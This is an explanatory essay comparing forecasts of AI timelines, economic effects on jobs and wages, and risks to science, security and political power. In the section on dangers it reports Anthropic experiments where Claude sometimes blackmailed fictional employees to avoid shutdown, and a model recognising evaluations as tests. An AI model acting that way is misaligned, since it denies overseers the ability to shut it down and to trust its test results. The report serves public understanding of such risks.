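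He thinks 2027 is less likely because AI research needs some creativity, which models have not yet shown in a transformative way. He cites mathematicians who tried a Gemini model on about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, only one of which they considered interesting. He is also unimpressed that nobody can point to a more striking machine insight in the ten years since AlphaGo's "Move 37" in the board game Go.

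Clark also suggests watching for an earlier event, a smaller model that trains its successor from start to finish, which he thinks could happen within a year or two. This would be cheaper than with a frontier model and would involve the work of fewer people. A benchmark called PostTrainBench already measures one part of the job, in which agents take a small model that has had only its basic training and try to make it more useful. By April, the best agents scored 25% to 28%, while versions trained by people at AI companies scored 51%. Clark considers this quite meaningful, but the agents were still far behind on a task with clear scores.

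Kokotajlo's dates have moved both later and earlier. Lifland, who wrote the OpenBrain scenario with him, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029. Three months later he had moved it to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his own forecast by a similar amount. The group's next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shortened the timelines slightly again and reported somewhat more confidence in them. Both 2027 and 2029 are therefore out of date as statements of Kokotajlo's median.

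### What remains after matching definitions

Two people can agree about the course of AI progress and still give very different dates because they define the milestone differently. Suppose both expect METR's time horizon to keep doubling every four months from twelve hours in February 2026. One forecasts when a model can do a month of a person's work, and says May 2027. The other uses Google DeepMind's minimum for ASI, crudely interpreted as a single task that would take ten thousand experts ten years. That is about 200 million hours of work, or 24 doublings from twelve hours. Those doublings take eight years, so the second forecaster says February 2034, almost seven years after the first. METR's measure was never meant for projects of this size, and a large team's work is more than one long task.

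The same applies to some of the dates in the table. OpenAI's target of March 2028 is earlier than Clark's date of the end of 2028, but OpenAI expects people to supervise its automated researcher, while Clark's model would train its successor alone. OpenAI could meet its target, and Clark's event could follow nine months later. Hassabis's five years end in early 2031, but something that might happen "within five years" might also happen next year, so his remark is compatible with every other date in the table, though it gives little support to the early ones.

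In other cases, comparing definitions reveals a disagreement. If we spread Clark's 30% for 2028 evenly over the year, his forecast reaches 50% around the end of August 2028, about two months after Kokotajlo's median. But Kokotajlo's milestone is probably easier to reach. A company could value AI more than all its software engineers while still needing those engineers, or needing researchers to decide what to build. For a model to train its successor alone, AI would also have to do the remaining human work in training. Clark therefore seems to expect faster progress than Kokotajlo, although their dates are almost the same.

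The gap between Amodei and Kokotajlo is larger. Amodei thinks powerful AI, which he calls a "country of geniuses", is likely within a year or two, meaning by mid-2028, if the scaling laws continue. Kokotajlo gives only about even odds that by then there will be AI that a company would choose over its programmers.

Amodei's forecast depends on the scaling laws continuing, which narrows this gap a little. For example, if he thought they had a 70% chance of continuing and that powerful AI would then be 70% likely, the overall chance by that route would be 49%. Kokotajlo gives about the same probability, but for an automated coder, which is a far less capable system. The two forecasts could still agree if both men expected an automated coder to become powerful AI within weeks, but if they expected that step to take longer, Amodei's forecast for powerful AI would be much earlier than Kokotajlo's.

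Researchers also disagree about whether current methods are enough. Amodei's forecast requires only that scaling continue, while Genewein and colleagues think today's methods need several additions to reach even the median person's level. These positions are closer than they look, because large companies are already working on most of the additions and Amodei may count such improvements as part of scaling. But someone who thinks AI needs a different way of forming concepts has good reason to expect much later dates.

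### How lab researchers and academics divide

Most of the dates come from a few prominent people. Interviews that Field and colleagues held in August and September 2025 give some idea of what other researchers thought. Seven of the 25 participants worked at frontier laboratories and four had done so before. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The interviewers found ten of the participants through recommendations and professional connections, so the proportions are weak evidence about the field as a whole.

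Participants agreed more than the split between laboratories and universities suggests. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of AI research, and finally runs whole research projects. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement. Participants disagreed mainly about whether the path was already clear, and laboratory researchers were more confident than academics that it was.

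Participants gave two kinds of explanation for this. A former laboratory researcher said that people inside had seen earlier objections to fast progress proved wrong. Academics described a culture in which criticism is rewarded and people remember decades of broken promises in AI. One doctoral student said that raising the idea of an intelligence explosion could make a person look like "a bit of a crackpot". Laboratories also attract people who already believe in rapid progress, and some participants pointed out that these companies have to impress investors. Because of this self-selection, agreement among a laboratory's researchers is weaker evidence than it seems.

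Not everyone fitted the pattern. One frontier laboratory researcher objected to the idea that self-improvement would suddenly start working one day, and expected it to be much more gradual. A doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change the field, but expected AI to find, within one or two years, ways to make the main phase of training significantly more efficient. A survey might therefore class this student as a sceptic or a believer, depending on whether its questions were about AI doing original research or AI improving AI.

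The participants also disagreed about whether outsiders would see the most capable research models. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep them for internal use and a fifth expected a public release. The rest thought it would depend on the company or on government. (The paper's abstract says that 17 of the 25 expected models to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments, which doesn't match these figures.) One former laboratory researcher argued that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries, so selling access would waste that computing power. A startup founder argued in effect that laboratories have to sell access, because they need to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue. If companies keep these models to themselves, the event Clark forecast could happen on schedule without outsiders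 knowing.

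## What the forecasts imply for growth, jobs and wages

An AI model that could train its own successor would change the wider economy only if people put such models to work. A forecast of capability therefore implies nothing about growth, jobs or wages without further assumptions. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper published by Anthropic in September 2026, spells out such assumptions for the United States up to 2030. It describes modest, substantial and extreme scenarios, without assigning probabilities to them.

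### How tasks add up to an economy

Korinek and colleagues treat every job as a bundle of tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language companion to the paper, uses a nurse as its example. AI can't bathe a patient, so that task stays as it is. AI may augment other tasks, such as drafting discharge instructions, by helping the nurse do them faster. It may automate others completely, such as charting vital signs or ordering supplies. It may also create new tasks, such as checking how well an AI system decides which patients need care first.

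Being able to use AI for a task is different from using it. The same task comes up millions of times a day, and one hospital may use AI for it while another doesn't. So the paper multiplies two numbers:

share of work done with AI = m × d

Here m is the share of human work, weighted by pay, that AI can affect. The other number, d, is diffusion, or how often people use AI when that work comes up. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues put m at 14% and d at 10%, so people were using AI for about 1.4% of the country's work. The scenarios assume the following for 2030:

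| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for it (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | about 120% |
| Share of it that AI automates | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

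Suppose the nurse works 40 hours a week and her job is typical of "cognitive" work in the substantial scenario. The cognitive occupations are management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62% of workers. In the model, all AI use is in these occupations, so the 12% of all work that involves AI is about 19% of theirs, or 7.7 hours of her week. AI takes over 5.8 of those hours. She uses AI to do the other 1.9 hours of work in about 1.2 hours, and spends 1.4 hours on new tasks. That frees about five hours, an eighth of her week.

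Her hospital could use the time for more care or employ fewer nurses. Across cognitive occupations, employment falls by only 3.9% in this scenario, because demand for the work people still do rises as the economy gets richer.

The example also shows how coarse the model is. It has only two groups of occupations, and healthcare practitioners, including registered nurses, are in the cognitive group, where jobs disappear. Yet Anthropic's companion page names nursing as a job that displaced programmers might move into. Nurses do a lot of physical work and may well gain from AI, but the model puts them in the same group as programmers.

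### The three economies in 2030

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wages of cognitive workers, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages of other workers, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
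| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The modest scenario is close to an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, and the substantial one resembles forecasts that banks and consultancies circulated in 2023. The extreme scenario goes far beyond both. Korinek and colleagues compare it with studies of very rapid AI progress, including the OpenBrain story by Kokotajlo and colleagues.

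To a first approximation, AI raises productivity across the economy by

0.6 × m × d × a

where 0.6 is labour's share of income and a is the natural logarithm of the gain on each task. In the substantial scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. GDP rises by more than that because AI makes capital more useful and businesses add 13.8% more of it, including chips and data centres.

AI affects wages in two opposing ways. When it automates a task, everything employers used to pay people for that task goes to the owners of capital, even if the saving is small. But cheaper production also makes the economy richer, which raises demand for the work people still do. Which effect is larger depends on how easily businesses can add capital. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.7% higher than without AI on the paper's central assumption, 30.1% higher if capital is available without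 limit, and 9.2% lower if capital is much scarcer. A shortage of chips and electricity could therefore lower wages as well as slow AI progress.

The average wage is a poor guide to how workers fare in this scenario, because it leaves out people without jobs. Total labour income is only 0.5% higher than without AI, so almost all the extra output goes to the owners of capital.

Cognitive workers lose out through some mixture of lower pay and unemployment. If employers could cut pay immediately, the extreme scenario would reduce cognitive wages by 42% and leave only 2.6% of cognitive workers unemployed. If pay adjusted very slowly, wages would end up 2.8% higher than without AI, but unemployment among cognitive workers would reach 24%. Korinek and colleagues assume that half of the gap closes each year, and acknowledge that economists disagree on this number. The 17.9% figure is therefore much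 less certain than the finding that cognitive workers would lose a lot.

Transfers could still leave everyone better off. Without AI, labour would earn 60% of income and cognitive workers would earn 62% of that, or about 37% of GDP. In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers lose 31% of their income, which equals 11.6% of GDP without AI, or about 9% of the larger GDP with AI. A transfer of that size, roughly Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore their income and leave the rest of the economy more than 20% better off. Korinek and colleagues note that no government has ever made transfers on this scale in response to a new technology.

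Compensating cognitive workers could be harder in a less dramatic future. In one variant, AI is only as capable and as widely used as in the substantial scenario, but it automates 90% of the work it affects, creates no new tasks, and arrives when capital is scarce. GDP is then 7.2% higher, and compensating these workers would take 84% of the gain. The outcome for workers could therefore depend on how companies use AI as well as on how powerful it gets.

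### Where self-improvement enters

Faster research contributes little to growth in the model. Korinek and colleagues assume that research spending rises in line with GDP and that new ideas get harder to find. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than without AI. Self-improving AI can affect the results only through the values chosen for m and a, so the model can't test whether AI doing AI research would produce explosive growth. More than one economist who reviewed a draft thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

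Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require recursively self-improving AI and rapid adoption. If a model first became able to train its successor at the end of 2028, the deadline in Clark's forecast, businesses would have one year to adopt the results before the date of the scenario. On the paper's adoption curve, businesses at the end of 2028 would already have to be using AI for about 42% of the work it could help with. So the extreme scenario requires adoption to start growing rapidly before a model can train its successor, unless models gain that ability well before Clark's deadline.

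### The job-loss warnings

Dario Amodei told Axios in 2025 that AI could push American unemployment as high as 20% and eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, as Garicano recalls in *Take the ‘messy’ job. It will pay off*. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026), gives his full unemployment range as 10% to 20%.

The extreme scenario's 11.9% is near the bottom of that range, and the highest overall unemployment rate in the paper is 15.2%, in the variant where wages adjust very slowly. But these results don't rule out 20%, because the model excludes recessions and the possibility that people who lose their jobs spend less, causing others to lose theirs.

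Amodei's unemployment figure of 10% to 20% implies that many experienced workers would lose their jobs too, because losing half of entry-level office jobs would not raise unemployment that far. If one cognitive job in eight is entry-level, half of those jobs would be just under 4% of the labour force. Even if nobody who lost one found other work, unemployment would rise from 3.8% to about 7.5%. The paper can't test the claim about entry-level jobs because its model doesn't include workers' age or seniority.

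In an interview broadcast in November 2025, Amodei said that AI would at first help junior staff in fields such as finance and consulting and eventually replace them. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, he expected significant effects within one to five years but said their scale and timing were hard to predict. By June 2026, 凤凰网 reports, he was writing that large and lasting job losses might be inherent in a technology that reproduces human cognitive abilities so broadly.

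A forecast of lasting unemployment contradicts the model by Korinek and colleagues, in which unemployment is a problem of transition. Displaced workers eventually find jobs in occupations that AI doesn't affect, and all workers end up earning the same wage, which is typically higher than before. This result depends on AI remaining unable to do the work in those occupations. The model stops at 2030 largely because it leaves out advances in robotics.

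Tao Lin, a safety researcher at Anthropic, expects AI to reach the other occupations too. In a November 2026 interview, reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns Almost All Humans Will Become*, he predicted that practically everyone will eventually become permanently unemployable. He expects displaced workers to find new jobs for a while, until AI can do those as well. He expects AI to match top experts in nearly every field by around the end of 2027, but thinks joblessness will take longer. According to Kiến Thức's *Nhà nghiên cứu Anthropic cảnh báo AI có thể xóa sổ*, he thinks automating manufacturing, transport and in-person services would require robots and heavy investment. Lin and the paper could therefore both be right about 2030. If robots later became cheap and capable, the 33.6% wage gain for other workers in the extreme scenario would probably disappear.

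### How fast AI spreads

In KMUW's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the*, Jack Clark says AI will get "really, really good" but enter the economy more slowly. In the model's extreme scenario, AI could do half of all work. If people used it only a fifth of the time, as in the modest scenario, it would be involved in 10% of the economy's work, slightly less than in the substantial scenario.

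The same applies to Amodei's "powerful AI". If it could do all cognitive work but diffusion stayed at its 2026 level, people would use it for about 6% of the economy's work. Amodei could therefore be right about what AI will be able to do by 2028 but wrong about its effect on jobs.

The best-known argument that AI will spread slowly is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. In their view, AI methods can improve quickly, but useful products take longer to develop, and organisations take longer still to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors while they kept layouts designed around a steam engine, and large productivity gains came nearly forty years after the first power stations. In fields such as medicine, where mistakes can be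 dangerous, adopters also need evidence that a product is safe, which a more capable model doesn't provide by itself.

Korinek and colleagues assume that diffusion follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%. Their curves stop at 2030, but extending them makes the scenarios easier to compare with the history of electricity. On the extended curves, use would take 19 years to rise from 10% to 90% in the modest scenario, under nine years in the substantial one and about six in the extreme one. Narayanan and Kapoor's "decades" would therefore fit the modest scenario or a slower one.

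Forecasters at the laboratories can reply that AI is already spreading faster than this. They can cite Wiblin's expectation that OpenAI and Anthropic would be earning at least $200 billion a year by the end of 2026, and how quickly Claude took over most of the coding at Anthropic. AI also reaches customers through computers they already own. If a model can use email, documents and software as a remote employee does, a company may be able to give it work without redesigning everything first.

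The revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but weaker evidence that its use has spread widely. Even if every dollar came from American customers, $200 billion would be less than 0.7% of a $30 trillion economy. A company can also earn a lot from software firms while hospitals buy little. Anthropic's own use of Claude may be the least typical case, since its staff build the product and can test most of what it writes. The remote-employee argument seems stronger to me than the revenue figures, but a hospital would still have to decide who is responsible when such an employee makes a mistake.

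Census Bureau data show that 18% of American firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI in late 2025. Korinek and colleagues use these data but set diffusion at only 10%, because firms that use AI do so for few tasks and only some of the time. That estimate may be too low, and so may their estimate of how much work AI can affect, which counts assistance at half weight and ignores tasks with little AI use. If both were twice as high, people would already be using AI for 5.6% of the economy's work, more than the modest scenario assumes for 2030. Some reviewers objected that the modest scenario understates what the data already show.

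### The American labour market in 2026

There was no sign of mass unemployment by the end of 2026. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) puts the unemployment rate at 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Some of the latest fall came from people leaving the labour force. *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 178,000 people left that month and that employers cut 6,000 jobs. But layoffs in October were the lowest since mid-2024, and job openings had reached their highest level in more than two years, mostly in white-collar sectors, according to *Job gains shrivel in November as people flee labor market* (Missoula Current, 2026).

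These figures are weak evidence against Amodei's warning. Anthropic's three scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027. Even in 2030, overall unemployment in the substantial scenario is 4.6%, a tenth of a percentage point above the actual rate in November 2025. AI could therefore transform much office work without noticeably changing the national unemployment rate.

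This also explains why Anthropic's economists and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, may disagree less than they seem to. In July, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that Peter McCrory, who co-wrote the paper, saw no significant impact of AI on the American labour market. McCrory was describing the present, while Amodei's forecast still had several years to run.

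If AI is affecting employment, slower hiring is a more likely first sign than layoffs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than pre-pandemic trends would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers cautioned that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the gap. The timing supports these explanations, since the decline began when few companies were using AI for much of their work.

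Their evidence about junior jobs is more relevant to Amodei's warning. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. Anthropic's own study in March, which Kiến Thức summarises, found no systematic rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI, but it found signs of slower hiring of people aged 22 to 25 in some of them. Both results fit the first stage of what Amodei described, though a decline of 3% to 8% is much smaller than the half he warned of.

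Some companies are instead hiring more junior staff and fewer senior executives. The chief executive of Bartesian, which makes home cocktail machines, says AI tools have let him do this, according to the Los Angeles Times. Senior executives fell from 50% of the company's staff to 10% in five years. Bartesian is only one company, and growth alone tends to reduce the share of executives, but its example shows that AI need not always replace the least experienced people.

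Manual jobs grew, as the model would predict, but probably for a different reason. By October, factories had added 101,000 jobs in 2026 and construction firms 95,000, after both cut jobs in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). Much of the demand came from building data centres, on which spending had nearly doubled in a year to an annual rate of $105 billion. In the model, manual jobs grow because AI makes office work more productive and the whole economy richer. The model leaves out the construction boom, so these jobs don't confirm its mechanism. They could also disappear if companies stopped building.

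The evidence on finding new work is more worrying. In November, 28% of unemployed Americans had been out of work for at least 27 weeks. Infokava's *US jobs market unexpectedly stalls* (2026) cites Indeed Hiring Lab's finding that this was the highest share outside a recession since 1950. The modest scenario assumes that displaced workers can change occupations as easily as they did in the 2010s. If people are already struggling to find jobs while unemployment is low, the slower re-employment in the other two scenarios looks more realistic, though AI may not be the cause of their difficulty.

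Labour's share of income is harder to compare with the model, because Korinek and colleagues start from a conventional figure of 60% and the official measure is lower. Brown (2026), in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, reports that the official measure fell to a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026. That is already below the 56.1% that the substantial scenario gives for 2030, so a fall of about four points from its mid-2026 level would be a better sign of that scenario than the level itself.

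For the next year or two, how people use AI may be a better guide than either measure. In January 2026, 52% of sampled conversations on Claude.ai involved AI helping a person and 45% involved automation, according to IBTimes UK. Automation accounts for about three quarters of use by businesses and developers who connect Claude to their own software, and Anthropic has seen users increasingly delegate whole tasks. If this continues, the substantial scenario's assumption that AI automates 75% of the work it affects will look reasonable.

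AI adoption should also distinguish the scenarios earlier than unemployment does. In the paper's modest scenario, people would be using AI by the end of 2027 for about 14% of the work it could help with, compared with 19% in the substantial scenario and 25% in the extreme one. Surveys would have to measure how much of their work people do with AI to tell the scenarios apart, because the share of firms that use it at all could be the same in all three.

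## What the forecasts imply for science, security and political power

Even in the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, AI barely adds to the stock of ideas by 2030. By contrast, Dario Amodei predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* that biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. His later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes the dangers of the same technology. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo wrote about the struggle between states to control it. All these forecasts depend on how quickly AI running in data centres can change the world outside them.

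### What intelligence can't speed up

An air force needs both planes and pilots, so extra pilots are little use once every plane has one. Amodei asks what would run short in the same way if intelligence were plentiful, and lists five limits:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments can't begin until an earlier one has finished.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
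- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so even vastly more computing power lets people predict only slightly further ahead.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments change slowly, and an AI that respects people can't simply override them.
- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around most of these limits eventually, for example by replacing some animal experiments with experiments on cells. He therefore rejects both the idea that powerful AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

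Amodei is most optimistic about biology because he thinks a few discoveries, mostly of new tools, drive over half of its progress. Often the same few people make these discoveries, and make them later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Amodei infers that the field is short of talent more than money, and that many such discoveries are independent, so AI systems could work on them at the same time. The AI he has in mind would design experiments and direct robots or people to carry them out, as well as analyse the results.

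The CRISPR example is weaker evidence than it looks, because people remember the neglected clues that turned out to matter. A biologist who had followed up every odd feature of bacteria would have spent most of their time on dead ends. AI could generate more promising ideas, but laboratories would still have to test them.

If these discoveries account for half of biology's progress and become ten times as frequent, as Amodei expects, while the other half continues at its present pace, biology would advance 5.5 times as fast. Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress. A century of progress in that time would require AI to speed up the rest of biology too, including clinical trials.

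### A drug trial

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and the statistics support him. By a common rule of thumb, a trial that compares two equal groups needs about

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Here p is the average survival rate across both groups, and d is the difference between them. Suppose half the patients with some cancer survive for a year on the existing treatment. If a new drug raises this to 55%, the trial needs about 1,600 patients per group. If the drug raises it to 90%, the trial needs only 21 per group. Doctors could recruit 42 patients much faster than 3,200.

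Researchers would learn little about safety from a trial that small. If a side effect kills one patient in 1,000, they have to give the drug to about 3,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Someone dying of cancer might accept that uncertainty, but a healthy person taking a pill to prevent Alzheimer's probably shouldn't.

Amodei's example of a fast approval is the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which took nine months. He thinks they should have taken about two. But the virus was spreading so widely that researchers soon saw whether vaccinated people caught it less often. A trial of a drug against a disease that develops over twenty years would take much longer. Amodei recognises this problem for drugs against ageing and hopes for biomarkers, measurements that show early whether a treatment is working. Researchers would first have to establish that a biomarker predicts a longer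 life, which could also take a long time unless they already had suitable records.

He assumes that each drug takes about a year from start to finish and that a treatment needs "a few tries". Three tries in a row would take three years, but if each took six years, they would take 18, however many AI biologists were working on other drugs. The forecast for medicine therefore depends heavily on trials becoming much shorter.

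Some of his predictions go beyond a compressed century. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year and suggests that AI could make reductions of 95% or more possible. At that rate, they would fall by 64% in fifty years and 87% in a hundred. A 95% reduction would take 148 years, so AI would have to improve on the existing trend as well as speed it up.

Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) gives more weight than Amodei does to human imperfections and to institutional and legal constraints. This is the strongest objection to his timetable, because a regulator can require a six-year trial however good the AI is. Amodei's best reply is that doctors and patients generally use new medicines once regulators approve them, whereas public opposition has held back nuclear power for decades.

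Other critics think Amodei is too cautious. They ask why AI would stop at the level of human geniuses, and whether anyone can be sure that a much more capable system couldn't get around the limits on his list. Amodei expects AI to improve itself, but he thinks the same limits would reduce the effect on other sciences. He seems to be right about drug trials, at least at first, because even with a better theory of ageing, researchers testing a treatment would still have to wait for patients to age.

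### The same abilities used for harm

In January 2026, Amodei sorted the dangers of powerful AI into five classes and proposed defences against each.

| Danger | How it could arise | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| AI with harmful aims | Training gives a model destructive goals, and tests miss them | Training on a written set of values, inspecting the model's internal workings, monitoring, transparency laws |
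| Mass destruction by individuals or small groups | AI guides unskilled people through making a biological weapon | Filters on models, screening of DNA orders, vaccines and other protection |
| Seizure of power | A state or company uses AI for drones, surveillance, propaganda or strategy | Keeping chips from China, arming democracies within limits, scrutiny of AI companies |
| Economic disruption | Many people lose their jobs and a few become extremely rich | Better data, taxes on the gains, philanthropy |
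| Indirect effects | Biology changes too fast, or people become dependent on AI or lose their sense of purpose | Trustworthy AI that helps people anticipate problems |

On the first danger, Amodei rejects the argument that powerful AI will inevitably seek power, because real models have a mixture of humanlike motives instead of a single goal. But he thinks training is so unpredictable that something could still go badly wrong. In Anthropic's experiments, Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who were about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also recognised some evaluations as tests, and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass them.

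Critics who are more worried about AI have a good answer to Amodei's point about single-minded AI. They argue that power helps with almost any goal, so a model with a hundred motives may have as much reason to seek it as a model with one. This doesn't show that a model would act on that reason, since most people could also use more power and never try to seize it. But people get tired and need others to cooperate, and those limits may not apply to AI, since a company can run millions of copies of a model.

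Amodei argues that AI could give would-be mass killers the skill to make a biological weapon. Most of them lack that skill now, and the few people who have it usually have good careers and a lot to lose. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. A very small chance would still be small after doubling, but models have improved a lot since then.

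Amodei thinks the best objection is that few potential attackers would follow instructions patiently for months. The risk depends heavily on how few. Suppose AI gave 100 million people the necessary ability, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of carrying out an attack in any given year. There would be an attack every ten years on average, and a 63% chance of at least one in any given decade. If each person's yearly chance were one in 100 billion, the chance of at least one attack in a decade would be about 1%. Nobody knows which figure is closer, so Amodei's argument relies on how terrible an attack would be.

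Screening orders for synthetic DNA would reduce the danger of biological attack even if AI added nothing to it. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order supplied material containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. A competitor could save that money by leaving them out, which is a good reason to require such filters by law instead of relying on each company's goodwill.

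Amodei's five limits constrain attackers less than doctors. An attacker doesn't need to prove a substance is safe or get a regulator's approval, and a contagious disease spreads by itself. A vaccine has to work reliably, and then health services have to deliver it. AI could therefore make some kinds of harm easier before it brings the cures described in Amodei's first essay, even if it is equally good at harmful and medical biology.

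In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) calls the essay partly a marketing message because its remedies match how Anthropic already presents itself. Quartz similarly describes it as a positioning statement by someone who asks society for restraint while helping to lead the AI race. Amodei's arguments may still be right, but his interests are a reason to check which remedies would hurt his own company. Keeping chips from China would mainly hurt Anthropic's competitors, while the taxes he supports could fall heavily on Anthropic and its founders.

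### Who would hold the power

Amodei worries more about governments and other powerful organisations than about lone attackers. Dictators currently depend on soldiers, police and informers, who sometimes refuse orders. Automated drones and surveillance systems might remove that limit on their power. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the greatest threat, followed by democratic governments that turn AI on their own citizens, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own.

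Wealth could concentrate power without anyone using force. John D. Rockefeller's fortune equalled about 2% of the American economy, a share that would be about $600 billion today. Amodei put Elon Musk's fortune at roughly $700 billion. If AI also made most people's work unnecessary, they could no longer pressure the rich or governments by refusing to work.

Amodei thinks that a country without powerful AI would be helpless against a rival that had it, like mice fighting humans. His argument about war depends mostly on this claim, which fits poorly with his account of medicine. AI engineers might design a better drone in a day, but factories would still need time and materials to build a million of them. A lead of a few months would be more useful for a cyberattack than for an invasion. Amodei suggests that AI might also find hidden nuclear submarines or disrupt the satellites that detect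 missile launches, though he admits this may not be feasible.

Aschenbrenner (2024) also believes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that this prospect will lead the American government to take charge of AI development by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The companies might stay nominally private, as Boeing does when it builds military aircraft.

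Aschenbrenner's model for this change is the American response to COVID. In early 2020 officials were still playing down the virus, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than a tenth of GDP. He expects a frightening demonstration of AI to have a similar effect. But COVID's death toll rose visibly every day, while an AI incident might be over before officials agreed on what it meant.

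He also thinks the government should be involved. Start-ups can't protect their models from foreign spies, he argues, and no chief executive should control something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He trusts courts, elections and military law to restrain a government more than he trusts a company's board, citing how OpenAI's board collapsed when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. That is a fair criticism of boards, but nobody has tested whether constitutional checks would still work if a president needed far fewer people to carry out orders.

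### How Aschenbrenner's forecasts have fared

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) compares Aschenbrenner's essay with events up to May 21, 2026. Dubach is a blogger who relies largely on other people's figures, but many of the outcomes are public. The claim below about Chinese access to American research comes from Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

| Claim from June 2024 | Result so far |
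|---|---|
| Models would gain a lot from thinking longer about each problem | Borne out, starting with OpenAI's o1 four months later |
| Models would soon master GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test | Borne out: the score he cited was 60%, and a later model reached 94% |
| Electricity would hold back American data centres | Largely borne out: the wait for large gas turbines reached six years |
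| AI would earn technology companies over $100 billion a year by 2025 or 2026 | On course, if Wiblin's estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic is right |
| Key AGI breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months | Not established, since a successful theft could stay secret |
| Democracies would form an AI coalition | Not borne out by May 2026 |
| A government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028 | Not yet due, but no merger by May 2026 |

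Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have done much better than his political ones. Dubach points out that a careful reader of industry research could have made most of the technical forecasts, though Aschenbrenner was several months ahead of the general view. Political decisions are harder to predict. Aschenbrenner expected the government to treat the technology as a military secret, but in May 2025 the Trump administration scrapped a rule restricting exports of AI chips, and that December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell some advanced chips to China, subject to a 25% levy.

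Some signs of the project he described have appeared. In November 2025 Trump invoked the Manhattan Project when he ordered the national laboratories to use AI to speed up science. Leading AI companies signed an accord with the White House in September 2026, but it is voluntary and falls far short of a merger under government control.

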